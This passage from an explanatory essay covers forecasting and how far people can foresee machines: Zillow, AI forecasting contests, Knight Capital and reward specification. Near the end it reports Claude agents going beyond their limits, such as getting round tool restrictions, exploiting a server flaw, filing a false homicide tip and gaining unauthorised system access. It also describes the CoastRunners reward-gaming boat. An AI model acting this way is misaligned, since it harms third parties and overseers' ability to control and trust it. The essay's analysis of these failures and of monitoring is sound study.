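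A rough calculation suggests that the amounts managers added to offers explain much of the $304 million loss. The loss comes to about $31,000 for each home Zillow bought in the third quarter. That is about 8% of its average sale price, and managers had allegedly added 4% to 8% to the offers. Managers also chose to buy three homes for every one they sold. According to the shareholders, they had cut contractors' pay, and contractors then refused jobs, so unrenovated homes piled up. Each delay made Zillow rely on a longer-range forecast.

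The model was still at fault. Managers raised the offers because its forecasts had been too low, and they would not have needed to if its errors had stayed within 2 points. Their correction was then as badly timed as the forecasts. On this evidence, the model's errors made the business fragile, and the losses were large because management expanded it so quickly.

Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty helps explain why buying more homes didn't protect Zillow. Suppose its error on a typical home was 5%, and the errors on different homes were unrelated. Across the 9,790 homes it owned at the end of September, the errors would have mostly cancelled out, leaving an average error of about 0.05%. Zillow could spread the risk of misjudging a kitchen in this way. It couldn't spread the uncertainty about what prices would do after a pandemic, because a slowdown in the market affects every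 home at once.

Sellers may have made matters worse by choosing which offers to accept. Only 10% of serious sellers who asked Zillow for an offer went on to sell to it. Suppose every home is worth $400,000, and the model offers $380,000 for half of them and $420,000 for the rest. Its average error is zero. But if owners accept only the high offers, Zillow overpays by $20,000 on every home it buys. The owners have the local knowledge that Hayek described, such as how noisy the neighbours are, and the offer gives them a reason to use it against the buyer.

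Zillow's purchases probably had little effect on national prices. Americans sold 6.1 million existing homes in 2021, and Zillow bought about 0.6% of those sold in a typical quarter. It may have affected prices in neighbourhoods where it bought many homes, but most of the distribution shift came from the pandemic.

### Whether retraining can keep up

Fagan applies the argument about change to law. He takes two conditions for machine learning from the computer scientist Leslie Valiant. The machine must be able to detect a pattern, and the pattern must continue in later cases. Fagan thinks law often fails to meet these conditions because there may be too few cases, people find ways round rules, and innovation keeps changing what people do. He expects machines to take over stable, self-contained areas of law, and people to remain central wherever the law or the behaviour it governs is changing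 quickly.

Fagan illustrates the shortage of cases with a rule of thumb that a machine needs about 5,000 labelled examples of each category to match a person. Of the prisoners Wisconsin released in 2011, only 2,379 reoffended within three years, less than half that number. The rule comes from a 2016 textbook. It is a poor guide to simple formulas, which can work with a few hundred cases, and to language models, which have already learned from vast amounts of text. The three-year wait is harder to avoid. If a new drug or law changed who reoffends, the change would not appear in the records for several years.

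Fagan also argues, citing quantum physics, that truly spontaneous acts give a computer no input to work on. His conclusion does not need such a strong claim, because an invention can have ordinary causes and still be missing from every dataset.

Fagan offers the essay as a scheme he has not validated. Its main weakness is that it compares machines against perfect prediction rather than against people. To show that people should decide in changing conditions, he would need evidence that they adapt better than machines.

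One reply is that a machine can be retrained faster than a person can relearn. Fagan himself imagines that Ke Jie, a Chinese champion of the board game Go, changes the rules so that players can capture pieces only at the edges of the board. He thinks Ke would easily beat AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, but only until the program had retrained. Retraining might not take long. In 2017 DeepMind gave a later version, AlphaGo Zero, only the rules and let it play against itself. After three days it won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. A person needs years to become a professional, and each player has to learn separately, whereas a company can copy a retrained program to all its computers at once.

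AlphaGo Zero learned so quickly because it could generate millions of games without waiting for events in the world. Zillow could not generate its data this way. A forecast of prices six months ahead can't be checked for six months, however fast the computers are. Retraining too readily is also dangerous, because a model that gives more weight to the latest trend will predict further rises with the most confidence just before prices stop rising.

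People can sometimes adapt to a change before there is data about it. When New York changed its bail law in 2019, a judge could read the new statute before the first hearing under it, while a model trained on old cases would have kept making predictions in the same way until its makers updated it. A language model can also read the statute, so this advantage is no longer unique to people. But neither could learn from the text how defendants would behave under the new law.

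## How well AI now forecasts world events

Forecasting contests directly test whether reading more gives a machine better foresight. People and AI systems give probabilities for events that have not happened yet, such as an election or an interest-rate decision, so no contestant can have learned the answers from old records. Organisers then compare the forecasts with the outcomes.

### Scoring a forecast

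The usual measure is the *Brier score*, the squared gap between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (probability − outcome)².

Before the American elections of November 2026, a group of expert forecasters gave the Democrat Josh Turek a 52% chance of winning Iowa's Senate seat. On the betting site Polymarket, the price of a bet on him implied 43%. Turek won, so the experts scored (0.52 − 1)² = 0.23 and the market scored (0.43 − 1)² = 0.32. Lower scores are better, with 0 for a perfect forecast and 0.25 for always answering 50%.

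One race is too little to judge a forecaster's skill, so contests average scores over many questions. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) reports average scores of 0.086 for the superforecasters and 0.101 for Polymarket over 16 races, assuming the Democrat wins the undecided race in Alaska. Sixteen races is still a small sample, especially because a national swing can affect many of them at once.

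The experts were *superforecasters*, people who have repeatedly finished near the top of forecasting tournaments. The psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues identified the first of them in the 2010s, and the company Good Judgment now sells their forecasts.

A low score can also mean that the questions were easy. If only 10% of the events in a contest happen, someone who answers 10% every time will average 0.09 without knowing anything about them. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) therefore compares language models with this kind of constant answer. On Polymarket questions settled after mid-2025, four Claude models from 2025 scored between 0.183 and 0.192, while the constant answer scored about 0.216. The models saw only the question and could not look anything up, so their small advantage came from general knowledge learned in training. The systems that now compete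 with the best human forecasters also search for current news.

### ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, runs an ongoing contest called ForecastBench. Half of its questions are *dataset questions*, which a program generates from regularly updated figures such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of armed conflicts. The rest are *market questions*, taken from sites where people bet on events or post forecasts of them. Market questions more often concern one-off events with no long series of past figures.

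In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information on each, collects forecasts from several language models and has another model combine them. Its p-value was 0.41, meaning that if Cassi and the superforecasters were equally accurate, luck alone would produce a gap at least this large 41% of the time. Two xAI systems had p-values of 0.16 and 0.15, and one from Google DeepMind had a p-value of 0.14. None of these results shows a real difference, but a test with too few questions can miss one.

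The superforecasters in this comparison gave their answers in 2024. The AI systems answered later questions, so the Forecasting Research Institute has to adjust the scores for difficulty, and it warns that this adjustment becomes less reliable with time. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026 but does not appear to have published results by early December.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the 2024 round also handicapped people. The superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly revised their answers, whereas they normally discuss questions in teams and update as news arrives. Good Judgment also thought many questions were too easy to answer from records, including one about whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup. The company has a commercial interest in how human forecasters compare with AI, but the institute shares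 its complaint about the old baseline.

### Whether the machines copy the market

On market questions, ForecastBench shows contestants the market's price from ten days before their forecasts are due. A system could do well by repeating that price. Good Judgment pointed out that forecasts from an older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. The company also described a Financial Times test on American interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system did about as well as the market and cited market prices as a main source.

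Superforecasters reportedly beat the market on interest-rate decisions. Before a rate cut in September 2025, they gave it a 100% chance, while the market stayed in the low 90s. They were right, but the extra confidence improved their score very little. A 90% forecast would have had a Brier score (squared error) only 0.01 worse when the cut came, and 0.19 better if it had not. A few successes of this kind can't show whether such confidence is justified.

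*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) tested the suspicion on all of ForecastBench's market questions. Of the 527 entries with enough settled questions, 442 did significantly worse than the market. None demonstrably did better, after allowing for the few among hundreds that would beat the market by luck.

Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. Others had singled out both before Dominus did the analysis, so it is also fair to test each on its own. In those tests, both beat the market (p = 0.004 and p = 0.017). On the 57 settled market questions that the superforecasters had answered, their average Brier score was 0.083 and the market's was 0.100. Like Cassi's system, the superforecasters had seen the market price, so the best people and the best machine probably both added information to it.

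Dominus says entries had to beat the price that contestants saw, but the statistical test uses the price on the day forecasts were due. That later price was somewhat more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.077 compared with 0.084 on the questions where Dominus knew both prices, so some entries may have beaten the price they saw without passing the test. The result also doesn't prove that any system copies, because two good forecasters who read the same news will often give similar answers.

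Some of the institute's own, simpler entries provide clearer evidence, because it ran the same models with and without the market price. It scored them on a scale where always answering 50% earns 50 and perfect foresight earns 100. According to Dominus, the typical score was 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price unchanged would have earned 70.9, so these models typically made the market's forecast worse.

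A market price combines what many traders know, much as Hayek thought the price of tin did. A machine can use that scattered knowledge just by reading the price. This is a real benefit of computational reach, but a hospital that wants to know how many nurses will resign next spring can't get it, because nobody is betting on those resignations.

### Professionals against bots

Metaculus, a forecasting website, avoids relying on an old human baseline by having people and AI bots forecast in the same season. In its FutureEval series, ten professional forecasters answer some of the same questions as the bots. In spring 2026, Metaculus scored 173 bots on 297 questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter, and the professionals answered 99 of those questions.

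Metaculus hides the Pros' forecasts from the bots. For the bot team, it picks the ten bots that did best on questions the Pros did not answer, so that a bot cannot join through lucky guesses on the shared questions. On a yes-or-no question, each team's forecast is the median of its members' answers. The score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bots' probability for what happened to the Pros' probability for it. Zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the Pros did better. For example, the bots would score −20 if they gave 49% to something that happened and the Pros gave it 60%.

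| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | includes 0 (p = 0.935) |

The intervals for 2024 and 2025 are so wide that the apparent decline up to mid-2025 may be luck. The jump between then and spring 2026 is too large to be luck. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports an average gap of 0.26 points in the latest season, equivalent to the bots giving 59.8% where the Pros gave 60%. If the teams were equally good, luck would produce a gap at least that large 93.5% of the time.

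The best individual forecasters were still people. Four of the ten Pros beat every bot in summer 2026, down from nine in spring. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, far below the team of ten bots. Averaging cancels errors that differ between forecasters, but the weaker bots seem to have added more error than they cancelled.

Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, argued in 2025 that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. He reversed that view in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026), crediting the machines' speed and capacity. For one question, Preseen's system read election results in Amharic-language documents from Ethiopia's election board. In half an hour, a model can do research that would take him a week. On his account, people often rely on judgement because they have no time for analysis, and a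 machine that does the analysis needs less judgement.

If so, greater reach improves foresight, but only modestly. Systems that can read far more than any person now forecast about as well as a small group of very good human forecasters.

### Forecasts of what an action would do

Contests of this kind ask what will happen. Somebody making a decision needs to know what would happen under each available choice. Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026), in *ForecastBench-Sim*, distinguish three quantities:

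- P(*Y*), the probability that *Y* will happen;
- P(*Y* | *X*), the probability of *Y* in cases where *X* happens, which is a *conditional* forecast;
- P(*Y* | do(*X*)), the probability of *Y* if somebody makes *X* happen, which is a *causal* forecast.

Suppose 30% of defendants with an ankle monitor miss their hearing, compared with 10% of those without one. The conditional forecast for a defendant with a monitor is then 30%. But if judges give monitors only to people who would otherwise have missed 40% of their hearings, the monitors lower the risk by 10 percentage points. A judge who relied on the conditional forecast would conclude that monitors cause missed hearings and stop using them.

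Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, suggests that a machine could get from conditional forecasts to causal ones by making a separate forecast for every combination of relevant facts, then comparing cases that differ only in the action. Ten yes-or-no facts would require 1,024 forecasts, too many for a person but easy for a machine. The method works only if the ten facts include whatever made the judge choose a monitor, and a defendant's manner in court may not be among them.

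Ordinary contests can't check causal forecasts, because nobody sees what the same defendant would have done without the monitor. The institute's researchers therefore turned to simulations, which they can rerun from the same starting point with one thing changed. In November, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) followed the first paper with a larger set of tests, in a paper also called *ForecastBench-Sim*. They tested 24 language models on three simulated worlds, and ran each world forward 1,000 times from most starting points to find the true probabilities.

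One test of conditional forecasts used Freeciv, a strategy game in which rival civilisations compete. The models read a report on a game, made a forecast, received one true fact about what happened later, and forecast again. When the fact mattered, they moved their forecasts in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time, but often by the wrong amount. On average, the new forecasts were no better than the old ones, with a typical error of about 34 percentage points. A baseline that ignored the fact and used only how often the event had happened in other games had a typical error of about 25 points, and no model beat it.

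No model beat the corresponding baseline on ordinary yes-or-no Freeciv questions with middling probabilities either, so this result doesn't show that conditional reasoning is the models' particular weakness. They may have understood the game poorly, and most of them had as little time to reason as the settings allowed.

The causal test used a simulated epidemic among 5,000 people. The models had to forecast new infections if a quarter, half or nearly all of the population received a vaccine on day 21. All 23 models that answered every question did better than a forecast that ignored the vaccine, and more capable models generally did better than weaker ones. But in the version without a vaccine, only 7 of 24 models beat a few standard textbook equations that used only figures from the same report. When a process is well understood, a simple formula can still outperform a broadly trained model,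 unless the model uses the formula itself.

A third test world, a simulated city, was used for rare events such as disasters. Their true probability averaged 1.5%, but the models' average forecasts ranged from 5% to 30%. More capable models overestimated by less. Errors of this size would change decisions. In the earlier example of ovarian tumours, surgery was worthwhile above a risk of about 6%, so a forecast of 10% would lead to a needless operation for a patient whose true risk was 1.5%.

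Little is known about how well people answer such questions. The first Freeciv paper included only ten human participants, too few for a useful comparison. Alexander reports that experts at the institute thought AI was still worse than the best superforecasters at conditional forecasts, but would not say whether it was better than an average intelligent person.

### Long horizons

Most questions in forecasting contests settle within weeks or months, while a pension reform or a new railway has effects for decades. Waiting for enough long-range forecasts to settle would also take decades, so researchers have to use simulations and old records instead. In the first tests with the strategy game Freeciv, the error on numerical forecasts was almost five times as large at 210 turns ahead as at 30.

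Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, found that more capable models can make worse forecasts of quantities that grow faster and faster but may suddenly stop growing, such as infections or prices. They asked models for a range of possible values rather than just a yes or no. With American measles records from 1928 to 1962, more capable models gave better forecasts two weeks ahead but worse ones twenty weeks ahead, because they were better at spotting the growth and so extended it further. In a similar test with steady growth, they kept their advantage even when the growth broke off.

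In one forecast of 1980s Brazilian prices, the model Claude Opus 4.6 identified currency reform as a possible end to the hyperinflation but still followed the trend, and its central forecast was about seven million times too high. A Brier score would barely reflect an error like this. On the question "Will prices more than double?", a forecaster who expected prices to triple and one who expected them to rise a millionfold would both answer close to 100% and get the same score.

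It is unclear how general this problem is. Telling the models that a series showed COVID-19 cases in a named country restored the stronger models' advantage, but naming the hyperinflations made no difference. In the November tests, stronger models did better on numerical Freeciv questions at every horizon tested, up to 150 turns ahead. In the same November paper, models on average set the upper part of their ranges too low for both Freeciv and the measles records. Users therefore can't correct these forecasts with a simple rule such as always discounting the high estimates.

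### Forecasts of AI progress

Forecasters have done badly at predicting AI's own progress. According to Alexander, in summer 2026 the best human and AI forecasters put the chance of AI solving a Millennium Prize problem that year at only 5%. These are famous mathematical problems, each with a million-dollar prize. Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026) reports that in September OpenAI's agents solved the one about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow.

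A 5% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.90 when the event happens. That doesn't prove the forecast unreasonable, since one in twenty such events should happen. Alexander's case rests on forecasts that were too low year after year. Another example comes from *How well can large language models predict the future?*, in which Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger recalled in October 2025 that the statistician Nate Silver expected AI to need 10 to 15 years to match top forecasters. The economist Tyler Cowen expected one to two years. The institute announced likely parity nine months later, sooner than either had predicted.

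Some experts doubt that the pattern shows a fault in the forecasters' methods. Errors in forecasts about AI are also less independent than they look. If AI improves faster than expected, forecasts about mathematics, programming and forecasting will all be too low, just as one slowdown in the housing market made all of Zillow's prices too high.

Still, the habits that win forecasting contests could plausibly cause this error. Metaculus tells its own bots that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo, because the world usually changes slowly. This advice is sound for most questions but fails when change is fast. As Popper's argument implies, forecasters could not foresee the content of the proof, so they had to guess from the pace of earlier discoveries. Machines made the same mistake as people, even though they had read more about that pace.

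### Whether people and machines have reached the same limit

If people and machines with very different reach get almost the same score, their remaining error may be irreducible. The contests give several reasons to doubt this.

The FutureEval results are the strongest evidence that forecasts can still improve. If the Pros and the bots had both given the best possible probabilities from the same information, they would have agreed on every question. In spring 2026, the average gap between their scores was 1.25 points, but the width of the confidence interval implies that the gap on single questions varied by about 18 points, roughly the difference between giving 50% and 60% to what happened. The Pros did better on 64% of the questions, and many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. So on many questions, at least one team was well short of the best forecast or had information that the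 other lacked. Either way, someone who knew when to trust each team could do better than both.

Parity may also be temporary if machines are still improving faster than people. The bot team's score rose from −20 to about −1 in less than a year. It gained only about one more point by summer, too little to tell whether progress has slowed. If part of a machine's score comes from reading market prices, its accuracy will stay close to that of the people who set them, regardless of how accurate forecasts could become.

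Simulations make it possible to measure how far forecasts fall short of the best possible, because repeated runs reveal the true probabilities. In the November tests, every model fell far short in Freeciv. Some of that gap was unavoidable, since the models had only a written report and not the full state of the game. In the epidemic simulation, equations that used only the information in the report beat most models, so part of the models' error there was avoidable.

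A machine that forecasts only as accurately as people can still be more useful, because it is faster and cheaper. Alexander notes that hiring a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. A health ministry with thirty possible vaccination plans could hardly afford to have people forecast the results of each, but a machine could forecast them all in an afternoon. The forecasts would have to be causal, predicting the effect of each plan, and once the ministry chose one plan, it could never find out how accurate the forecasts for the other twenty-nine were.

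## Why people may not foresee what a powerful machine will do

If a health ministry let a machine choose the vaccination plan, rather than only forecast the effects of each plan, the ministry would also need to foresee what the machine would do. This can get harder as the machine gets more useful. A program that compares thirty plans in an afternoon is valuable because no team of people could do the same work in time, but that also means no team could check the program's work by repeating it before the ministry has to act.

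### Wiener's argument

*Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) describes a checkers program at IBM that, after 10 to 20 hours of learning, could beat the person who had programmed it, using tactics that nobody had foreseen. It learned by going over past games and adjusting how much weight it gave to each feature of a position. Wiener used the program as a counterexample to the belief that nothing can come out of a machine that nobody put into it. Many people held this belief and concluded that they could always step in and change a machine's course.

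Wiener accepted that people might eventually understand any machine they build. But a machine that works faster than they do, even if it is no cleverer, may finish its task long before they understand it. Their criticism would then come too late to prevent any damage.

An off switch is not enough, because people also need to know when to use it. Wiener compared people who lack this knowledge to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles work but who falls over because he cannot sense his body's position. In another example, the owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum output and goes bankrupt with a large stock of unsold bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. He had plenty of time to press the switch but lacked information about demand.

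Wiener concluded that if people cannot effectively interfere with a machine once it has started, they had better be sure that its purpose is the one they really want and not "a colorful imitation of it".

Arthur Samuel, who wrote the checkers program, published a refutation in the same journal later that year. He held that a machine has no will and "nothing comes out which has not been put in" unless it malfunctions. He and Wiener could both be right. The answer to a long multiplication follows entirely from the two numbers, but most people can't say what it is without working it out. Samuel's reply counts against the idea that machines form purposes of their own, but Wiener's warning about time depends only on the weaker claim that people cannot work out a program's consequences before it acts.

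### A condition on reaction time

The philosopher Sandberg, in *There is plenty of time at the bottom*, makes a similar point about organisations. An empire loses a province if the rebels can dig in before troops arrive from the capital. Applied to machines, the argument gives a condition for keeping control:

time to notice + time to understand + time to respond < time until the harm is irreversible.

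Because the times add up, one slow stage is enough to lose control. Knight Capital, a broker involved in about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, lost control this way on 1 August 2012. It settled with the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American markets, without admitting or denying the commission's findings.

The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the fault to a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. The function broke customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges, using a counter to determine when to stop. In 2005 Knight moved the counter and did not test the function again. In July 2012 a technician installed new code on seven of eight servers but missed the eighth. The new code reused the signal that had once switched on the old function. When trading opened, orders that reached the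 eighth server therefore activated the old function, which kept sending orders because it had no working counter to stop it.

In 45 minutes, 212 customer orders produced 4 million trades, or about 1,500 a second. Knight was left with $6.65 billion of positions it did not want and lost more than $460 million on them. The loss averaged about $10 million for each minute of the fault, although it also depended on the prices at which Knight could close those positions.

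Knight could have noticed the fault before it lost any money. From 8:01 that morning, 89 minutes before the market opened, its systems sent staff 97 e-mails that named the old function. Nobody acted on them, because Knight had not designed them as alarms. When trading began, senior staff quickly saw a large position building up, but they could not tell where it came from, since the account also held positions from other sources. They then removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which set off the old function on those as well.

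Staff could have stopped the losses without taking time to understand them, because disconnecting the system from the market works whatever the fault is. The SEC found that Knight had given its technology staff no clear guidance on when to disconnect. The formula for deciding when a prediction justifies acting can provide some guidance. Suppose that disconnecting needlessly would cost $1 million in lost business, and failing to disconnect during a real fault would cost $100 million. Staff should then disconnect whenever the probability of a real fault is above 1 / (1 + 100), or about 1%. If the system has built up a huge position that nobody can explain, the probability is well above that.

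A program could have reacted even sooner. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account but had not connected the limit to anything that could block orders. At the positions' average rate of growth, the account would have passed the limit in less than a second.

The faulty code was simple, and a programmer who had read and tested it could have predicted what it would do. People can fail to foresee what even a simple machine will do if it is fast and nobody has looked at the relevant part for years.

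The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010 arose from many trading programs reacting to each other. According to *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, a report by the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, an investment firm was selling 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. Its program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders bought some of the contracts and traded them rapidly among themselves, which raised the volume, so the program sold faster. It finished in about 20 minutes, whereas an earlier sale of similar size had taken the firm more than five hours. The futures fell by more than 5% in under five minutes, and some shares briefly sold for a cent.

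At 2:45 p.m. the exchange's computers automatically paused trading in the futures for five seconds. The pause helped even though nobody understood the crash at the time. Prices steadied when trading resumed, and most shares were back near their earlier prices by about 3 p.m. The regulators published their explanation almost five months later, and others still dispute how much the one large sale mattered. In 2015 American prosecutors charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with manipulating the same market that day, and he later pleaded guilty to fraud and to placing fake orders.

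### Automatic brakes and their limits

Sandberg distinguishes two gaps in speed that fast computers create. A *cybernetic gap* is between a system and whatever is meant to control it, and an *ethical gap* is between a system and the people who have to decide what it should aim for. An automatic brake can close a cybernetic gap, but people still need time to argue about aims.

A badly chosen trigger can make such a brake come on when nothing is wrong or stay off when something is. During the Flash Crash, the brakes on the whole stock market never came on because they required a fall of at least 10%. Sandberg warns that circuit-breakers can give people a false sense of security, because they stop the events somebody described beforehand but may let through anything else.

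Speed can also give people control they would not otherwise have. In Japan, a warning system stops trains before the shaking from an earthquake reaches them. Within 15 to 30 milliseconds of the start of a crash, an airbag's control unit determines whether to fire the airbag. Both systems work because people decided in advance what the danger is and what to do about it.

Trading programs have no such settled list of dangers, and competition discourages checking. In 2013 oil prices jumped after the Israeli military posted a message about the Yom Kippur War, which had taken place 40 years earlier. A trader who paused to read the message properly would not have mistaken it for current news, but a trader who always paused would act too late when the news was real.

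Another way to meet the condition is to give people more time before the harm becomes irreversible. Sandberg mentions compulsory delays on stock markets. A benefits office could similarly wait two weeks before carrying out a computer's decision to stop somebody's payments, to give the claimant time to object. An airbag could not wait, and a country under attack might not be able to either. A missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Moscow and Washington, but only about 5 between Islamabad and Delhi.

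### Foreseeing the end but not the means

The owner of a chess engine can predict that it will win without predicting its moves. The best-known example is move 37 by the Go program AlphaGo, in the second game of its March 2016 match against Lee Sedol. Several professionals took the move for a mistake. AlphaGo estimated that a human player would choose it about once in 10,000 times. AlphaGo won the game, and players now admire the move.

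Two games later, Lee played a 78th move that AlphaGo had not predicted. The program's replies again looked strange, but this time they were mistakes, and Lee won. According to Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, the program went wrong on move 79, but its estimate of its chances of winning did not drop until about move 87. Experts watching a system stronger than themselves may be unable to tell a brilliant decision from a blunder when it happens, and the system's confidence may not help them.

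In Go, the worst result of this is a lost game, because the rules state exactly what counts as winning. Wiener was more worried about goals that people had stated badly. He imagined a machine that learned to fight a nuclear war by playing war games. If the scoring did not match what the country wanted, the machine could win on points while the country was destroyed.

Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, described a harmless example in *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (2016). They trained a program to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course. They assumed that learning to score well would also mean learning to finish the race. Instead, the boat circled endlessly in a lagoon, hitting the same three targets each time they reappeared. It kept catching fire and crashing into other boats, but on average it scored about 20% higher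 than human players.

Greater reach makes such results more likely. Suppose that one plan in a thousand scores very well on the stated goal while defeating the intended one. A person who thinks of five plans has about a 0.5% chance of finding one. A machine that examines 100,000 plans will find about a hundred, and if they score higher than every acceptable plan, it will choose one of them. A weaker machine would be safer in this case because it would examine fewer plans.

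### Claude on real websites

AI agents now work on the open internet, where nobody has listed everything they should not do. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes cases in which Claude models exploited a basic software flaw on a server, submitted sensitive forms, obtained data that required a fee or an access token, or got around limits on their own web tool. Some of the websites involved belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases it had found had "minimal real-world impact".

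Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that in most of the cases, Claude could not complete a task as given and worked around a restriction instead of stopping, which Anthropic calls "persistence". The people who set the tasks knew what they wanted done, but had not foreseen how Claude would try to do it.

The case that drew the most attention involved Claude Haiku 4.5, which had the job of inventing example tasks and carrying them out on randomly chosen web pages. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) explains that the model's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit submitting forms. On 18 July the model reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and used the form there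 to report having seen someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description.

The website's records marked the tip as spam, and it never reached investigators. Anthropic told the police about it on 7 October, 81 days after the model sent it. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". If a detective had acted on it during that time, nobody at Anthropic would have known to intervene. (Whether the law would treat such harm as foreseeable is a separate question.)

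A human tester with the same instructions would probably have understood that inventing a witness in a murder case was unacceptable. This episode therefore resembles the boat race more than move 37. The model did something that people could easily have judged wrong but had not thought to forbid, rather than finding a plan too clever for them to follow.

Noticing what a machine has done is difficult partly because there is so much to look through. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four more serious cases, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. One case took place in January, but Anthropic didn't find it until August because its first search,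 of about 141,000 records, had left out some that it should have covered.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million records. A person reading one a minute without stopping would need more than 900 years. A first scan picked out 9.2 million records that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known cases and no others as serious. Machines can therefore find what people would never have time to find, but people then have to trust the machine doing the search. If the reviewing model resembles the one under review, both may fail to recognise the same kinds of bad behaviour.

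Anthropic has since turned off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. This is safer than trying to predict every misstep, but it makes the tests less like how customers use the models.

### Whether accuracy has to cost intelligibility

If people could read a model and see how it reaches each answer, they could foresee many of its decisions. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that a carefully built simple model usually predicts about as well as a complicated one when the data come in a table whose columns mean something, such as age or number of convictions. She disputes the common assumption that a model people can read must be less accurate.

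One of her examples predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. It predicts an arrest in only three situations:

- the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20;
- the defendant is 21 to 23 and has two or three previous offences;
- the defendant has more than three previous offences.

These rules are about as accurate as COMPAS, and a defendant's lawyer could apply them in a few seconds. Dressel and Farid's formula, which used only age and previous convictions, was also about as accurate. COMPAS's scores are hard to foresee mainly because its owner keeps the formula secret.

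Rudin explains this by saying that many models often fit the same data almost equally well, so at least one of them is likely to be simple. She also distrusts the common practice of adding a second, simpler model to explain an opaque one. An explanation that always agreed with the original would make the original unnecessary. If it agrees 90% of the time, it is wrong about one case in ten, and the user doesn't know which.

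An intelligible model can also reveal mistakes that an accuracy score hides. Rich Caruana and colleagues give an example in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). Records of pneumonia patients suggested that those with asthma were less likely to die. The pattern was real, but only because hospitals sent asthma patients straight to intensive care. A model that learned it would have scored well on past cases, but using that model to decide whom to send home might have killed people. After researchers found the pattern in a set of readable rules, they decided not to use a more accurate neural network on patients, because it might have learned other dangerous patterns that they could not see.

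Rudin's argument is weaker where individual facts have no meaning on their own. A doctor can learn little about a patient from a single dot in an X-ray or a single word in a medical note, and no short list of rules can do what a large language model does. Even with data in tables, a complicated model sometimes has a clear advantage. In the Dutch contest to predict births, the best model trained on government registers did far better than a simple formula. That formula was only a basic comparison, so a better simple model might have closed part of the gap.

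When a system cannot be simple, researchers try to understand the calculations inside it. This field, called *interpretability*, has made progress but has not made large models predictable. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Jack Lindsey wrote that Anthropic's team was moving away from trying to explain neural networks completely, which had proved difficult, and towards safety work that could be useful within 18 months. Researchers have had more success translating a model's internal activity into text. Anthropic already bases some of its production monitors on tools that do this, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

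A monitor can help people notice sooner when a model starts to go wrong, even if they can't fully explain how the model works. But because it detects problems only once they start, it can't help a hospital predict what a model will do before buying it.

### Opaque people and tested records

Human judgement can be hard to explain too. Angelova and colleagues could not work out what information helped some judges predict better than an algorithm. Asking people for their reasons does not always help. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. The shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody mentioned position as a reason.

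Society trusts people anyway, partly because of their records. Patients rarely ask how a surgeon decides where to cut, but they care how the surgeon's previous patients got on. Doctors also prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. Moor argued in 1979 that a computer's record could likewise show that it was competent to make certain kinds of decisions. On this view, a hospital can justifiably rely on a model it doesn't understand if the model has done well in careful tests.

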